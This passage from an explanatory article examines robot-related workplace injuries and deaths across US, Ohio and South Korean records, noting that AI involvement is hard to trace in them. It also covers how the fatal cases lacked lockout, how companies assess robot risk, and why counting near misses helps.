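Even if the claim about skulls is true, it doesn't prove that the robot was unsafe at work. Many conventional robot arms could do the same, and factories rely on fences, scanners and speed limits to protect workers from them. Such force matters far more in a robot meant to work beside people or in their homes. To judge the danger, an engineer would need to know the robot's speed, which part of it struck the test instrument and how the force changed over time, much as Svarny and colleagues recorded for their two arms. A trial could make those records public, but a settlement might keep them private.

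### Four sets of accident records

In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, searched a national census of fatal injuries for deaths involving robots. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) uses severe-injury reports from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda et al., 2026) also counts minor injuries. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) collects accidents from South Korea.

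| Records | Period | Cases | How people got hurt | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 24 during maintenance of the robot | 34 stationary, 7 mobile |
| US severe injuries | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | Stationary robots mainly severed fingers and broke bones in the head and torso; mobile ones mainly broke legs and feet | 54 accidents with stationary robots, 23 with mobile ones |
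| Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 58% through contact with objects or equipment, 21% through overexertion or strain | 76% in collaborative applications |
| South Korean accidents | 2009–2019 | 369 | 46% during operation, 43% during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation | Industrial robots |

The American records give the kind of work for 17 of the 24 maintenance deaths. In 12 of those, the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The Korean accidents "during operation" were similar. Lee and colleagues explain that they involved abnormal work, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, or checking whether the products were in order.

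If these records are a guide, the gearbox worker is in most danger after the arm has dropped a shaft and the plan has failed. A count of interventions at BMW would be more useful than the count of cars, because each intervention puts a person near a robot that has just done something unexpected. An AI planner could reduce interventions by recovering from a failed grasp without help, but it could also increase them if factories use it for jobs that conventional robots were never reliable enough to attempt.

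The share of deaths during maintenance rose from 42% in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017. More complete descriptions could account for the whole increase, because the share of descriptions that named the type of robot rose by the same factor of about 1.7, from 53% to 91%.

The definition of a robot-related death matters just as much. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 such deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne covered two more years but found a third fewer deaths. He read each description and kept only cases in which a robot was clearly involved, which probably explains much of the difference.

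In Ohio, yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for eight days or more fell by 61%. This is encouraging because factories were installing more robots. But Suresh and colleagues counted claims, not injuries per robot or per hour of exposure, so we can't calculate an injury rate from the fall. Ohio's state insurer also covers only about two-thirds of the state's workers. Companies that can show they are financially stable may insure themselves, so the data probably miss some of the largest factories.

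Suresh and colleagues' 76% figure for collaborative applications covers work such as assembly, material handling and welding in a shared workspace. Their data start in 2001, fifteen years before ISO published its specification for collaborative robots. Many of these claims must therefore involve ordinary industrial arms that someone was loading or unloading, so the figure doesn't show that arms designed for contact with people are especially dangerous.

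The Ohio records also show that the other lists miss most of the harm. Ohio alone had about 54 claims a year, while the severe-injury study found about ten accidents a year in OSHA's reports. About 85% of the Ohio claims involved only medical care or no more than a week off work. The remaining 159 claims averaged about $48,000 each and made up 91% of the $8.3 million total cost.

### Why AI rarely shows up in the records

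The data in all of these studies end before factories began to try robots like Figure 02. The severe-injury data run until 2022, the Ohio data until 2020, the Korean data until 2019 and the data on deaths until 2017.

Even current records would probably not show whether AI was involved. The American coding system for injuries has no code that covers only robots. Surgical robots, for example, share a medical equipment code with many other devices. Layne therefore searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "autonomous" and "driverless". Officials remove proprietary information from these descriptions before researchers receive them, so a search for a particular product wouldn't work. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* notes that a standard classification of robot-related injuries would help investigators find them.

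The descriptions are also short, at one to three sentences each in the Ohio claims. Without the robot's own logs, a reader cannot tell whether an entry such as "employee reached for a part and the robot arm struck his hand" describes an arm that was repeating a fixed program, following a new plan from a search algorithm, or being controlled by a vision-language-action model.

AI that only schedules production is even harder to trace in accident records. Suppose the software schedules too many gearboxes before noon, and the worker hurries and reaches past the nutrunner. The investigator would record the nutrunner and perhaps the worker's haste, but would record the schedule only if they asked why the morning was so busy. Even then, they might not record that software had made the schedule.

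### Three deaths and the checks they lacked

Investigations of single accidents contain more detail. NIOSH and its state partners have investigated several deaths involving robots. In the four that Layne describes, the robot still had power and nobody had locked it out. *Lockout* means fixing the power switch in the off position, usually with a padlock, so that nobody can restart the machine while someone is inside.

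The earliest of these deaths happened in 1984 in a die-casting plant in Michigan. Claims Journal (2019) reports that an operator entered a robot's cell without switching off the power, and the robot trapped him between its rear end and a safety pole. He had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a week of robot training three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*.

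A check of the robot's task plan would have found nothing wrong, because unloading castings was its normal work. A motion check would have helped only if it covered the back of the robot as well as the tool, and if sensors had tracked the man. Lockout would have saved him, and so would a gate that cut the power when opened. An engineer reviewing the layout could also have noticed that the gap between the robot and the pole was narrow enough to trap a person. His recent training makes it less likely that he didn't know the danger. An investigator would want to know whether operators often went in with the power on, and whether stopping the system reduced their output.

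In another case, an injection-moulding machine automatically started a cycle and killed a man who was on top of its robot, looking for tools recently used for maintenance. Lockout would again have prevented the death. An organisational rule against returning the machine to automatic mode until every tool is back in its place might also have prevented it. Claims Journal describes a death in 2001 at the same kind of machine, but in its account the man had put his head beneath the robot to look into the machine. If both summaries refer to the same accident, they give different positions for him, and an engineer would need to know which is correct when choosing where to put a sensor.

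The third machine, a laser-guided forklift, had stopped. It restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to remove a piece of debris from it. This is the accident that a logical check could most plausibly have caught. If a vehicle resumes as soon as an obstruction disappears, the person who clears the obstruction also triggers the restart. A model checker with the rule "after a stop for an obstruction, stay still until someone outside the path confirms" would find that sequence quickly. Hanna and colleagues listed the same hazard for their engine station.

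The first robot death in the United States, in 1979, also shows the need for monitoring. An arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker and kept operating, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes. A modern arm that detects contact would at least have stopped and raised an alarm.

In all of these cases, the machine had probably made the movement that killed the worker many times before. The missing protection had little to do with the quality of a plan, and a factory that buys an AI planner needs that protection just as much. A planner that changes the order of steps also increases the danger to anyone who relies on knowing the robot's cycle instead of locking it out.

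Press accounts tend to focus on the robot's mistake. After a robot killed a man at a South Korean produce plant in 2023, news reports said it had failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables. This suggests a sensing fault, but it isn't an investigator's finding about the cause. An investigation would also have to establish whether the robot had any sensor for detecting people, and why it could move while someone was within reach.

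### The people who assess the risks

Lee and colleagues also looked at how companies assess robots before an accident. They interviewed three experts from large Korean electronics manufacturers, each with more than 1,000 workers, about the main risks and how to assess them, and then examined three of the companies' own risk assessments. Smaller factories, or companies unwilling to share their assessments, may well do worse.

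The assessments together listed 70 hazards, 46 of them mechanical. None of the categories covered software that might choose an unexpected action. In the first case, a robot assembled camera modules less than 2 m from a worker, with no barrier. The company found that 20 of its 27 hazards needed immediate measures, "such as proper personal protective equipment". The worker wore a helmet, goggles and earplugs. None of these protects the hands and fingers, which were injured most often in the Korean accidents, at 31%.

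Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. They conclude that risk assessments should include workers' psychological and personal traits. Asking why people take risks is sensible, but investigators can stop too early if they accept "unsafe behaviour" as the explanation. If the gearbox arm drops a shaft ten times a shift and a proper shutdown takes five minutes, following the rules would take the worker 50 minutes a shift. The better remedy is a gripper that doesn't drop shafts or a quicker way to make the arm safe, consistent with the priority ISO 12100 gives to design.

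At a trade show in Chicago in mid-2026, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal that a humanoid that loses power can fall over and crush someone. David Reger, founder of Neura Robotics, said his company's 80 kg robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Collapsing releases about as much energy as toppling but confines it to a smaller area. This helps a person two steps away, but not one whose hands are in the same fixture as the robot's.

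Amit Goel of Nvidia argued that a robot's safety software and the software that does the work should exchange information often. Nvidia's new safety system interprets sensor data, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue when they are safe. This approach differs from the advice to keep safety functions separate from the planner, so validating the system would require measuring how often it wrongly lets the robot continue.

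Others saw the problem differently. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes slow wheeled robots, said people should keep the risks in perspective. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies training data for AI, told Koetsier that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in their systems for learning from failures. Cass may be right, but his company would benefit if robot makers agreed, and Porter's view also suits what his company sells.

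The Wall Street Journal's report quotes no factory workers. A useful survey would ask workers what they do as well as how safe they feel, because ratings can mislead, as they did in Rosen and colleagues' experiment. It could ask how often in the past month they reached into a cell with the power on, and what they were trying to fix. If the employer hands out the questionnaire, many will answer "never", so a union or an outside researcher should collect the answers anonymously.

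### What near misses would add

The Wall Street Journal's report also mentions a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Both incidents became known because they went viral. A factory needs a more dependable way to learn about near misses.

Near misses are useful mainly because they are common enough to count. Suppose the gearbox arm makes four protective stops a week within 15 cm of a hand, and eight a week after an update to the planner. Over four weeks before the update and four weeks after, the totals would be 16 and 32. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. If the cell injured someone once in ten years and the update doubled that rate, detecting the change from injuries alone might take decades.

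To be useful to other factories, a report should state what the person was doing, what chose the robot's movement, which software version was running and what prevented the injury. The protection worked as designed if the scanner stopped the arm, but not if the worker had to jump back in time, and the factory should treat that second kind of event almost as seriously as an injury.

Numbers from voluntary reports are harder to interpret, since they may rise because the cell has become more dangerous or because workers have begun to trust that they won't be punished for reporting. Stops that the controller logs automatically avoid this problem, but they cover only the time when the safety functions are on. Most of the deaths that Layne found happened during maintenance, when technicians may have bypassed the scanner and the log would show no protective stop. When the scanner is bypassed, the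 factory depends on technicians who are willing to report unexpected movements, such as the arm twitching while they clean its sensor.
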